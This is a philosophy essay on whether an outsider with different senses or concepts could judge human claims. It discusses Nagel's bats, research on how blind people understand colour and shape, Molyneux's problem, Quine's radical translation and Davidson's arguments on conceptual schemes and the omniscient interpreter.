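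Nagel chose bats for his 1974 paper because most people accept that bats have experiences, even though their main way of perceiving things is very unlike ours. Bats make high-pitched cries and locate objects by the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in their mouth, but Nagel says they would learn only what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat. He wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, and he thinks humans can't learn that by imagining it.

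Nagel's argument is about knowing an experience, so it doesn't show that humans couldn't judge what a bat believes about a moth. If a bat could tell us a moth was two metres ahead, an engineer could check by timing the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so it would cover the four metres there and back in about 12 milliseconds. Nagel relies on this kind of knowledge when he explains that bats use sonar to distinguish the size, shape, distance, motion and texture of objects.

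Suppose instead that the bat claims two moths sound alike to it. The engineer could reward the bat for choosing one of them and see whether it learns to tell them apart. This would be good evidence about whether the bat can hear a difference, but wouldn't reveal how either moth sounds to it. Nagel (1979) allows for such partial knowledge in *The Limits of Objectivity*. He thinks people could investigate the "quality-structure" of a sense they lack by observing creatures that have it. Similarly, a visitor without sight could discover from human behaviour that red looks more like orange than like green. That is a fact about human experience, so the bat argument still allows outsiders to assess some claims about experience.

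### What people born blind know about appearance

Unlike the engineer, who studies bats from outside, people born blind live among the sighted and talk with them every day. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied 20 people blind from birth and two sighted groups, with 20 people in a laboratory and 35 online. The blind participants and the laboratory group sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The two groups' choices of which animals to put together had a correlation of 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, but the blind participants' piles showed no such colour groups.

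Kim and colleagues think that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is, rather than mainly by remembering descriptions. This works better for shape than for colour, because most birds have wings but they come in many colours. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because when sighted participants described their piles, their colour descriptions were the shortest and most consistent, and their shape descriptions were the least consistent.

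The mistakes fit this explanation. Participants were asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape. 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, which are too fine to see easily, so in this case reasoning from the kind of animal was more accurate than relying on its appearance.

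Other researchers questioned how much this tells us about learning from language. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) proposed that people could learn about appearance from patterns in how words occur together. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied the same year that human learning is very different from tracking such patterns. The original study had also left open the possibility that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) examined how often texts use a colour word to describe an animal when they mention it. Blind and sighted people may also agree more about everyday objects than about animals, which many people in industrial societies know little about.

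*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that in a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two stop signs to be the same colour and two books to differ. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind person who said that polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat. The answer was wrong, but giving that reason requires understanding quite a lot about colour.

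A later experiment avoided the question of which colours things are. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours various man-made objects have. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to a book of fairy tales than to an instruction manual. Blind participants explained such answers by what the object was for, such as catching a child's attention. (A language model trained only on text gave similar but not identical estimates.)

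These participants could reason well with colour concepts and still be wrong about which things have which colours. An instrument could supply much of what they lack. A blind person can check the host's two tomatoes with a talking colour detector and understand the result. A visitor with no sighted neighbours would first need to learn what the detector's words meant.

### Children who have just gained sight

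In 1688, William Molyneux sent John Locke a question about someone born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If this person gained sight, could they tell which was which just by looking? Locke thought not. According to *Many Molyneux Questions*, he seems to have believed that sight and touch give us different ideas of a sphere. If they do, a visitor that knows shapes only by touch might lack the concept a sighted host uses when she calls something round.

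Richard Held and colleagues published the best-known test of this in 2011. They tested five patients aged 8 to 17, whom a project in India had treated for blindness from birth. Before surgery, all five could tell light from dark but couldn't make out shapes. Within 48 hours of surgery on their first eye, the patients felt or saw one large, simple block at a time and then had to pick it out from a pair.

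Patients chose correctly 98% of the time on average when they touched the blocks both times, and 92% when they saw them both times. When they had to find by sight a block they had only touched, they scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers later retested three of the patients with new blocks. All three did much better without any training, one of them after just five days.

This result supports Locke only if the patients could see the blocks well enough for a fair test, and they may not have been able to. They could have matched one seen block to another by comparing flat patterns of light and dark, without seeing either as a solid object. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* reviews evidence that people who gain sight late have lasting trouble seeing objects as solid. In one study, some of them counted the shaded part of a ball as a separate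 object. In another, 11 people could pick out the odd item in a display by its colour or flat shape, but could only guess when it differed in three-dimensional shape.

The paper also points out that touch may develop differently in blind people. Blindfolded sighted people recognise a triangle by touch faster in its usual orientation, but people born blind are equally fast in any orientation. If newly sighted people differ from others in both sight and touch, their failures reveal little about how the two senses are related in everyone else.

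Other patients have done better. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* describes two children in Ethiopia who were born with cataracts in both eyes. A few days after surgery, they matched felt shapes to seen ones almost perfectly, though they failed tests of depth perception. The researchers see this as a sign that the connection between sight and touch is innate. But the children may have learnt it in those few days, and two cases with incomplete medical records aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

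Experimenters can rule out such learning in animals. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in total darkness and kept each one for at least 24 hours with either smooth cubes or cubes made bumpy by protruding bolts. They then moved the chicks to a lit arena, where they could see a cube of each type but not touch it. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached a cube. Of the time they spent near either cube, chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% near the smooth one, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy cubes (p = 0.004). Chicks seem able to connect how a surface feels with how it looks without any earlier experience of seeing. Human children may be different, and preferring a smooth cube doesn't require a concept of a cube.

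Even if Locke was right about people, a visitor with only touch could still judge claims about shape. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that the newly sighted person could work out which object was which if they knew that one was a cube and the other a sphere. A cube has eight corners and a sphere has none, whether one examines them by touch or by sight. If the visitor gained sight, it might not recognise the first cube it saw, but it can check by touch whether the object on the host's table is a cube.

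### A description open to any investigator

Bernard Williams argued in *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978) that there should be a way to describe the world that doesn't depend on having particular senses. If two investigators picture the world differently and both have some knowledge, there must be a wider account that includes both pictures and explains why each investigator sees things that way. If that account still depends on what kind of beings they are, one can look for a still wider one. Williams called the limit of this process the absolute conception. Any able investigator could arrive at it, and it would explain how all the partial views arise and how anyone could come to have the absolute conception itself.

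Nagel describes how people get closer to a conception of the world that doesn't depend on their particular senses. They first realise that things cause their perceptions by affecting their bodies. They then notice that the properties responsible also affect other objects and would exist even if nobody perceived them. Finally, they try to describe those properties without mentioning how they look, feel, smell, taste or sound. He thinks creatures with other senses could share the resulting physics if they were rational and could do mathematics.

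The band strengths and receptor table for lights A and B are a small example. A visitor with no eyes could understand them, and they explain why the host sees a match and another visitor doesn't. They also offer an answer to Sextus. Humans needn't assume that their own impressions are accurate, because the same account explains both theirs and a goat's. Sextus could object that humans still had to use their senses to find the account. But if investigators with quite different senses independently get the same numbers, as the giants and the philosophers did, they have good reason to trust those numbers, which, like an invariant in relativity, don't change with the observer.

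Hilary Putnam criticised Williams in *Renewing Philosophy* (1992). To explain how people come to have their view of the world, one has to say what their words and thoughts refer to, and Putnam argued that physics has no notion of reference. An explanation still seems possible, because biology and psychology can explain why people treat the two lights as a match. Putnam's point has more force when the meaning of a claim is in doubt. The visitor can't learn from the receptor table whether the host meant "the same colour" strictly or loosely, and has to interpret her to find out. Putnam also objected that every description uses somebody's concepts. Williams replied in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000) that he had imagined a description whose concepts aren't peculiar to humans, not one without concepts.

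John McDowell, in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), rejects the idea that whatever the absolute conception leaves out must be less real. He holds that to be red is to be disposed to look red in the right conditions, so a ripe tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. He adds that nobody can understand what it is to be red without understanding what it is to look red. Williams could accept that redness is real but say that some investigators can't fully understand it. A visitor without eyes would miss something about redness, but it could still find out which human claims about the colour of tomatoes are true by watching how people react to them or by building a model of the human eye.

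Perspectival realists doubt that science is heading towards an absolute conception. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere starts from colour vision and extends his account to scientific instruments and theories. A gamma-ray telescope detects only gamma rays, and its images depend partly on how it works. Giere concludes that scientists can claim only that the world is roughly a certain way according to a particular theory or instrument.

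Anjan Chakravartty has objected that a limited instrument can still reveal facts that don't depend on any perspective. The visitor's extra receptor detects only one of the four bands, but anyone can accept that light A has a strength of 3 in band 1. Giere could answer that combining all the readings only produces a broader perspective, since band 1 might contain finer differences that no receptor picks up. Such differences would make the four numbers incomplete but not wrong, because the strengths of the finer parts would still have to add up to 3.

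Michela Massimi's *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018) leaves more room for outsiders. She thinks that the scientific perspective in which people make a claim helps to determine what would make it true, but that people with other perspectives must also be able to assess it. For example, physicists who treat water as a collection of molecules can assess claims about its viscosity made by those who treat it as a continuous fluid. Two perspectives can be connected without a single description that connects all of them, though a defender of Williams might ask how the physicists could assess these claims without a common description. The visitor needs only a rule for converting its own readings into the host's, which is much less than Williams hoped for.

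### What an objective description leaves out

Nagel accepts that the physical world can be described without relying on particular senses, but he denies that any such description could cover everything. However much scientists learn about a cockroach's sense of taste, he says, they won't know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He infers that an objective account of the world will be false unless it states that it is incomplete.

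In the same lecture, Nagel says that reality is not just objective reality, a phrase he repeats in his book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of the book, Williams doubts that the phrase captures what Nagel means. For Nagel, objectivity is a style of understanding, not a way of existing that some things have and others lack. This matters when an outsider judges a claim about taste. The cockroach's experience happens at a certain time and has causes, and an outsider can know all of that without knowing what the eggs taste like. If the host says that her eggs taste the same as yesterday's, the visitor could gather evidence from her behaviour and her nerves. If she says that they taste like *this*, the visitor could confirm that she is tasting something but wouldn't know what "this" was like.

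Some beings might not even recognise that humans make claims. Nagel suspects that there are creatures elsewhere in the universe so unlike humans that we couldn't recognise what they do as behaviour. A visitor that different from the host could measure every sound she made without noticing that she had claimed anything.

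## Whether a language we could not translate is possible

Before an outsider can judge what humans claim, it has to work out what their sounds mean. In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist with the same problem and called the task radical translation. The linguist is studying a language that no outsider has learnt and that resembles none he knows. He has no interpreter, so his only evidence is what the speakers say and do and what is happening around them.

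### Rabbits and rabbit stages

A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. The linguist can't test this guess only by waiting for the man to say more. Suppose the language also has one-word sentences for "Animal" and "White", and the man says "White" about one white rabbit and "Gavagai" about the next. He would have agreed to both sentences each time, but the linguist won't discover this by listening. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and see whether the man agrees.

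To do that, he needs to know which sounds mean yes and no. In Quine's story, the man answers either "evet" or "yok". The linguist repeats some of the man's remarks to him, and if the usual answer is "evet", then "evet" probably means yes. He can also reply to the man's remarks with each word and see which one the man takes more calmly.

With enough patience, the linguist can learn which sights would lead the man to agree to "Gavagai?" and which to disagree. Quine calls this the stimulus meaning of the sentence. He defines it by what reaches the eyes rather than by the presence of rabbits, because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer. If the same sights lead English speakers to agree to "Rabbit?", the linguist has ordinary evidence that the two sentences match.

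But this evidence doesn't settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because wherever one of these is present, so are the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist would first have to translate "the same". Suppose he points at a rabbit's ear, then a minute later at the same rabbit's foot, and asks "Gavagai plim gavagai?" If the man says yes, his answer fits at least three translations of the question.

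| "Gavagai" | "Plim" | What the man agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Is the same as | This is the same rabbit as that. |
| Rabbit stage | Is a stage of the same animal as | These are stages of one animal. |
| Undetached rabbit part | Is part of the same animal as | These are parts of one animal. |

The man is right on all three. Quine thought a translator could always make such adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, so rival translations could fit everything the speakers would be disposed to say. He concluded that there is no fact about which is correct.

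Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that rival translations of "gavagai" run into problems when the word is combined with others. If a speaker refuses to call a brown rabbit with a white tail a "white gavagai", the phrase can't just mean "white undetached rabbit part", because the tail is one. A defender of Quine could translate "white" as "belonging to an animal or thing that is white overall", but most linguists would reject this as clumsy. Quine answers that their preference for simple translations is a sensible working rule, not a discovery about the speakers.

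An assessor who only wants to know whether the man is right may not need to settle this. Williams (2008; not Bernard Williams) explains in *Gavagai again* that, for Quine, the choice between rabbits, slices and parts makes no significant difference to which sentences count as true. Highly theoretical sentences are more worrying, because Quine thought that two equally good translations of such a sentence could differ in truth value, provided that no observation would lead speakers to accept or reject the original sentence. An assessor's verdict on it could then depend on which translation the assessor happened to choose.

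Davidson, Quine's student, accepted that several interpretations can fit a speaker equally well but found this less alarming than Quine did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and took meaning to be the structure that all the good interpretations share. Meaning would then be an invariant, like the interval on which Ann and Ben agree.

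### What a different scheme would be

Quine's linguist has too many translations to choose from, and Davidson asks whether there could be a language with none. He argues against the idea that people might have conceptual schemes so different that reality is relative to a scheme. He treats a scheme as a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so people with a different scheme would have to speak a language that we couldn't translate. Translation fails completely if no significant range of sentences can be translated, and partially if some range can and some can't.

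According to one quick argument, complete failure of translation is impossible because any evidence that nobody could interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson believes the conclusion but doesn't want to make it true by definition. He adds that a speaker needs finely detailed beliefs and intentions to assert, for example, that perseverance keeps honour bright, and that it is hard to see how we could attribute these to someone whose words we couldn't translate.

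A chain of languages might seem to get round this. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that we can't translate Plutonian into English. Enough small differences between languages would have added up to a complete failure of translation. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian rather than doing something else. If they seemed to tell us so, we should wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

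New words don't prove a new scheme either. Davidson imagines that he is Minister of Scientific Language and orders people to stop talking about feelings and talk about states of the body instead. They obey, but for all he knows, they use the new phrases exactly as they used the old ones. People can also keep an old word and change what they mean by it.

Defenders of schemes therefore need to say what makes something a scheme, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson finds two kinds of answer in their work: a scheme *organises* reality or experience, or it *fits* them.

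We can only organise things that have parts. Someone organising a closet arranges the shirts and shoes in it, and would be baffled if told to organise the closet but not its contents. If a language organises nature, nature must already contain objects for it to sort. Two languages might sort these objects differently, and one might have no word that covers exactly the same things as some word in the other. But we can only point out such a mismatch if both languages pick out the same objects, and then much of one is translatable into the other. The same argument applies if languages organise experiences, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe. A language that picks out those experiences is already a lot like ours, and it would also need words for knives, railways and cabbages.

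"Fitting" applies to whole sentences or theories. A theory can fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false, so defenders of schemes must mean all possible evidence. But Davidson argues that saying a theory fits all possible evidence is just saying that it is true. A scheme different from ours would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but we can't translate. He thinks we can't make sense of this, because we don't understand truth apart from translation.

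### Convention T

To support this last step, Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a test for definitions of truth. Tarski's Convention T requires a satisfactory theory of truth for a language to imply, for every sentence *s* of that language, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*

where *p* is a translation of *s* into the language in which we state the theory. In a theory of truth for German, for example, one of these statements is

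"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

A theory can cover infinitely many sentences with a few rules. Suppose that "Schnee" refers to snow and "Gras" to grass, that "ist weiss" is true of white things and "ist grün" of green things, and that a sentence made by joining two others with "und" is true if and only if both of them are. From these five rules, we can work out that "Schnee ist weiss und Gras ist grün" is true if and only if snow is white and grass is green, and we can do the same for any longer sentence built from these words.

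Davidson thinks that Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. But nobody could construct a theory that satisfies it for a language they couldn't translate, because they would have nothing to put in place of *p*. Davidson infers that there is little hope of testing whether a conceptual scheme is radically different from ours if the test separates truth from translation.

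### Charity

Davidson then turns to partial failures of translation. If we can translate part of a language, perhaps we could use that part to show that the speakers' other concepts are radically different from ours. To test this, he asks how anyone interprets a speaker from scratch, a task he calls radical interpretation.

An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. But which sentences a speaker holds true depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes. If a speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, he may mean that there is a rabbit and believe that there is one. He may also mean that a storm is coming, and believe that rabbits run before storms. The interpreter can't tell which from the fact that he holds the sentence true, and has to work out both the meaning and the belief.

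The solution is to fix one of the unknowns by assuming that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position. The interpreter then looks for meanings that make the speaker's sentences true in the situations where the speaker holds them true. This is the principle of charity. Davidson says that "charity is not an option", meaning that it is required, because without it an interpreter could never start.

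Charity also applies to logic. If a translation makes the man sincerely assert that it is raining and not raining, the translator should suspect a mistranslation. We already interpret speakers of our own language this way. When someone answers "yes and no", we assume she takes the question in two senses.

An interpreter can still decide that a speaker is wrong. If the man says "Gavagai" on seeing a stuffed rabbit in poor light, it makes more sense to suppose he has made an understandable mistake than to translate the word as "rabbit or stuffed rabbit". Davidson sometimes describes charity as maximising agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this misleading, because an interpreter should attribute a false belief whenever that is more reasonable given what she knows about the speaker. She can do so more freely when a sentence is further removed from what they can both see.

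The companion who called a ketch a "handsome yawl" shows how we apply charity among ourselves. He had a clear view, so we conclude that he uses "yawl" differently than we do. If he had been looking into the sun, we might have concluded that he had misjudged where the mast was.

Sometimes it is unclear whether people differ from us in their beliefs or in their concepts. Quine mentions islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. A translator could conclude that they hold the strange belief that pelicans are their half-brothers, or that their word covers both half-brothers and members of a totem, in which case they have an unusual concept but no strange belief. Davidson holds that when others think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

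Davidson concludes that, because of how interpretation works, we "could not be in a position to judge" that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. He adds that if we can't make sense of the claim that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of the claim that everyone shares one either.

Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, is suspicious of Davidson's refusal to say that there is one scheme. There is only one set of all logically possible worlds, but we can still say what it is. Similarly, if every language is translatable into every other, we could call the whole set of languages a scheme and contrast it with noises that aren't language. Davidson had already defended his refusal on the grounds that talking of one scheme suggests we know what it would be like for there to be more. Goldberg seems right that it would make sense to say there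 is one scheme. But Davidson's argument gives us little reason to think this is true, because our inability to recognise a second scheme doesn't show that there isn't one.

### How much depends on Convention T

Davidson's case against complete failure of translation has several weak points. Goldberg notes that schemes may relate to the world in ways other than organising and fitting it. He thinks Davidson can concede this, because if the principle of charity rules out evidence of radical partial differences, it also rules out evidence of complete ones.

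Convention T is a bigger problem. It is Tarski's test for whether a theory of truth for a particular language is a good one. If we can't translate Plutonian, we can't write a theory for it that passes the test, but this is a fact about us. The Plutonians might still be saying true things, and might even have a good theory of truth of their own. Davidson himself says that Convention T doesn't provide a single definition of truth for all languages. He says only that it suggests something their concepts of truth have in common.

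According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson also changed the test in 1973, proposing that *p* need not translate *s* as long as *p* is true if and only if *s* is. He needed this change because he wanted to explain meaning in terms of truth, whereas Tarski had used translation to explain truth. But if we can use the concept of truth to find out what a foreign sentence means, it seems we must understand that concept at least partly before we can translate anything.

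The rewritten test is too easy to pass. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson answers that a theory has to work for the whole language. A theory that took "Schnee" to refer to grass would go wrong as soon as a German pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee". The theory must also be right about when a sentence would be true in other circumstances, and a German would still call snow white if the grass turned brown. A theory that meets these demands provides something very close to a translation.

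So Davidson can make his case by asking what evidence we could have that the Plutonians' sentences are largely true, without claiming that truth is unintelligible apart from translation. Suppose that whenever one Plutonian makes a certain sound over the radio, another soon arrives with a hammer, and that a different sound brings a saw. This would suggest that the sounds carry accurate information, but it would also let us start translating them, one as "hammer" and the other as "saw". In general, any evidence that a group of sentences is reliable is likely to reveal something about what they mean.

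This argument is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that it is hard to see how we could ever have good evidence for a complete failure of translation. It doesn't show that complete failure is impossible, or that we could translate everything the Plutonians say once we had worked out "hammer" and "saw".

### Nine-year-olds and Martians

In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel treats Davidson as someone who thinks that nothing can exist unless humans could conceive of it. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out his reply, which uses the example of people who permanently have a mental age of nine. They will never be able to understand some truths, for example in mathematics, that other adults can. There could equally be beings who understand truths that we never could. If the nine-year-olds used Davidson's argument to show that nobody has concepts they could never interpret, they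 would be wrong, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same argument were reliable when we used it.

Edward objects that Nagel explains why Davidson's view is counterintuitive but never addresses Davidson's reason for it, his appeal to Tarski. Edward also offers Davidson a way to accept Nagel's possibility. In his example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign, and the adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate, but doesn't understand it. In the same way, superior beings might know truths that we could translate into our language but never understand.

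The chess example shows that Davidson needn't think humans could understand everything, but it doesn't cover all of Nagel's cases. The nine-year-olds may be unable to follow some proofs because the proofs are too long, but other proofs use concepts the children can't acquire. Davidson only partly answers this, because he neglects one-sided failures of translation.

A better defence is that the difference isn't radical. The nine-year-olds and the other adults agree about dogs, dinner, rain and much else. That agreement is how the nine-year-olds could find out that they are missing something. They understand enough of what some adults say to know that those adults correctly predict eclipses to the minute. Nagel seems to be right that what we can interpret doesn't limit what exists or what others might think. Davidson may still be right that we could recognise such thinkers only if we shared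 a great deal with them.

*Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) describes and tries to answer a related objection that Timothy Williamson made in 1987. Cats can perhaps think some simple thoughts, but they can't think about complex numbers. Williamson suggests there could be Martians whose thoughts are as far beyond us as ours are beyond cats. They might speak fluent English and tell us that only the more childish parts of their language have English equivalents. He argues that Davidson therefore faces a dilemma. If all truths must be expressible in languages that humans understand, then either truth depends on human abilities or speakers of human languages are potentially omniscient.

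Mantykoski's first reply is that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality doesn't. Davidson held that cats have no thoughts at all, because they have no language, so humans aren't an intermediate stage between cats and Martians. If Martian is a language, its speakers can add their words to English. Many English speakers will never understand "Hausdorff space", a term from topology, but it is still part of English. The Martian words would also be part of English, even though no human would understand them.

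This reply keeps truth from depending on human abilities, but makes translation much less useful to an assessor. If the Martians coin an English word that only Martians can understand, no human can use it to judge whether what they say is true. The reply also does not refute Williamson's main point, since we would still have good reason to believe that the Martians had concepts we lacked. Davidson's doubts about the Saturnians are much less convincing when applied to beings who explain themselves in excellent English.

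Mantykoski's other reply is that if we couldn't learn Martian even in principle, it would be some kind of "superlanguage" rather than a language, and would have nothing to do with truth. This looks like the step Davidson refused to take when he said that the link between language and translatability should be the conclusion of an argument. If we call the Martians' speech something else, we still don't know whether they are right about anything.

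Differences in the senses raise a similar problem. Wolfgang Künne imagines a community of colour-blind people who apply one word, "gred", to everything that is red or green. They hold that all gred things are the same colour. If we translate "gred" as "red or green", their claim is false, although it seemed to be true in their language. Mantykoski answers that they would come to accept that red and green differ once they noticed how good other people were at finding strawberries. A charitable interpreter could instead translate their word for "the same colour" as "matching for eyes like ours". Their claim would then be true, and nobody would have to give up the distinction between red and green.

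### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn objects that Davidson conflates understanding a language with translating it. One of Kuhn's examples is the theory, held by eighteenth-century chemists, that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley called the gas we know as oxygen "dephlogisticated air".

A modern reader can replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" when Priestley describes breathing it. But there is no modern word for phlogiston, the substance he thought the gas lacked. Philip Kitcher suggested that historians could translate an old term differently in each passage, depending on what the writer was talking about. Kuhn replied that this would make connected statements look unconnected, because readers would no longer see that they shared a word. He thought that historians have to learn the old words as a group instead.

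Once the historian has done this, she can judge what the chemists said, even without a modern equivalent for every word they used. For example, Priestley was right that a candle burns more brightly in dephlogisticated air, but wrong that it gives off phlogiston.

Quine had allowed for something similar. His linguist could learn the language as a child would, and then ask himself when he would agree to a sentence. But Quine thought that two people who had learned the language perfectly could still translate it into English in incompatible ways. If so, fluency in a language does not determine how to translate it, even when everyone understands each other.

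Davidson objects that Kuhn describes the science of the past very well in modern English. Kuhn could say that he was teaching readers the old vocabulary, not translating it. Davidson could reply that once English speakers have learned the word "phlogiston", it is an English word, so English can now express what Priestley meant. This seems fair, but it changes the claim. Davidson would now be claiming that we can translate every language into English as it might become after we have learned that language, rather than into English as it is now, and Kuhn could accept that.

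Learning might also offer a new kind of evidence about whether translation can fail completely. Suppose a human child grows up among Plutonians, speaks both languages fluently, and tells us that she can't put any Plutonian sentence into English. We could hardly say that we had misunderstood her English, but her claim would still be hard to believe. She has to eat, sleep and keep out of the rain whichever language she is speaking, and if she knows what Plutonians say when it starts to rain, she can give us at least a rough translation of that. It would be much easier to believe her if she said that some Plutonian subjects had no English equivalent.

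### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that a being of a sufficiently different frame lacks the concepts of the claim it is judging. Suppose the sceptic means that the visitor shares none of the host's concepts. The visitor then couldn't interpret anything she said, and would have no reason to think that she had claimed anything. We, in turn, would have no reason to think that the visitor had beliefs that we couldn't interpret, as opposed to no beliefs at all. Such beings may exist, as Nagel insists, but the sceptic could never give us a convincing example of one. (Matti Eklund's alien languages, which would have kinds of meaning that no familiar language has, are an attempt to describe a more precise one.)

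If the sceptic means only that the visitor lacks some of the host's concepts, premise 3 is often true. But the visitor must share enough with the host to identify which concepts it lacks, and it can use what they share to try to learn the rest. If the host says that her blood is Rh-negative, a visitor that understands "blood" could ask what test she had and watch a nurse repeat it. The sceptic would have to show that the visitor could neither ever learn the missing concept nor check the claim in some other way.

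Davidson accepts local failures of translation, but denies that they could justify saying that people have a radically different scheme. His argument allows for local gaps because they depend on the agreement that charity requires. We can say exactly how the islanders' word differs from "half-brother" because we already agree with them about which things are pelicans and which are men. Hilary Putnam goes further and argues that two ways of describing things can differ importantly even where translation succeeds.

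If an assessor reports that a claim has no counterpart in its language, it should also say how hard it has tried to learn the missing words. A chemist who had read one page of Priestley might honestly report that "phlogiston" had no modern equivalent, and still be unable to judge whether the rest of the page was true.

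## Whether an all-knowing interpreter would find most human beliefs true

A chemist who has read one page of Priestley may misjudge him for lack of evidence. In 1977, in *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics*, Davidson considered an interpreter who lacks no evidence at all. He hoped to answer the sceptic who says that a person's beliefs might fit together well and yet be almost all false. His argument goes like this:

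1. There could be an omniscient interpreter, a being that knows everything about the world and sets out to learn what people mean and believe.
2. It would interpret people as we do, by relying on its own beliefs.
3. Anyone who interprets people in this way must find that they agree with the interpreter about most things.
4. Everything the omniscient interpreter believes is true.
5. So it would find that most of any speaker's beliefs are true.
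6. If people could be massively wrong about the world, this being could correctly interpret someone as massively wrong. By step 5 it couldn't, so the idea of massive error makes no sense.

If the argument works, an all-knowing interpreter would judge that humans are mostly right. Hurtado (1989), in *Ward on Davidson's Refutation of Scepticism*, mentions one kind of belief that the interpreter might be unable to share. When a man thinks "I am standing here", the interpreter can think only "he is standing there". But that thought is enough to tell whether the man is right, just as Ben can check Ann's report without moving as she does.

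### What the interpreter knows in advance

The "omniscient" interpreter must start out knowing every fact except those about what people mean and think. If it could read people's beliefs directly, it would have no need of charity, so step 2 would be false, and it could find a mind full of errors. Byrne adds in *Interpretivism* that if we give an interpreter the speaker's thoughts at the outset, it is trivial to say that the interpreter will get them right.

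To discover everything people believe, the interpreter also needs to know what they would have done in situations that never arose. Byrne describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit in some tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it and forgets it before the end of the walk. The walker did believe that there was a rabbit ahead, and would have mentioned it if a rabbit hunter had come along a moment later. When Davidson returned to the argument in 1983, he let the interpreter know what would cause a speaker to agree to any sentence. Byrne objects that real interpreters have no such knowledge, which makes it less clear that the omniscient one works as we do.

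Hurtado thinks this knowledge explains why Davidson was so sure that the interpreter could understand any language. For Davidson, as for Quine, what a sentence means depends entirely on what makes, or would make, speakers agree to it. An interpreter who knew all of that and still couldn't translate some sounds could conclude that they weren't speech. Anyone who thinks meanings could stay hidden from a perfect observer will reject this step of the argument.

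Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, reverses the argument so that we must be able to interpret the omniscient being, which we can do only if we share a large body of beliefs with it. Hurtado replies that the being might understand us perfectly and remain as inscrutable to us as God. He adds that understanding someone who merely had no false beliefs wouldn't help much, because that person might have beliefs only about chess. We could agree with them about chess and be wrong about everything else.

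### How much agreement interpretation requires

Jonathan Bennett, whom Ward quotes, thought that the omniscient interpreter made step 3 look less plausible. He argued that a being that knew everything could surely understand a creature so unlucky and so dim that it was wrong about most simple things. Ward answers that Bennett assumes the idea of such a creature makes sense, which Davidson denies.

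*Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters* (Reynolds, 1993) develops an example of Davidson's that helps to break this deadlock. Suppose someone believes a cloud is passing in front of the sun, but has no idea what clouds or the sun are made of and tells strange myths about both. This person still believes that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, and that nobody can hit either with a stone. If they denied all of this too, and said that clouds never appeared in the sky, we would have no reason to think their word meant "cloud".

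Reynolds uses "most" to mean broad agreement on many important topics, since nobody has a good way of counting beliefs. He also considers the objection that the argument protects only perceptual beliefs and the background beliefs that go with them. He thinks this is enough, because those are the beliefs sceptics try to cast doubt on with stories about demons and deceived brains. A community could still be wrong about its history, its gods and the causes of disease, and the omniscient interpreter might find it right only about things like rain, shade and stones.

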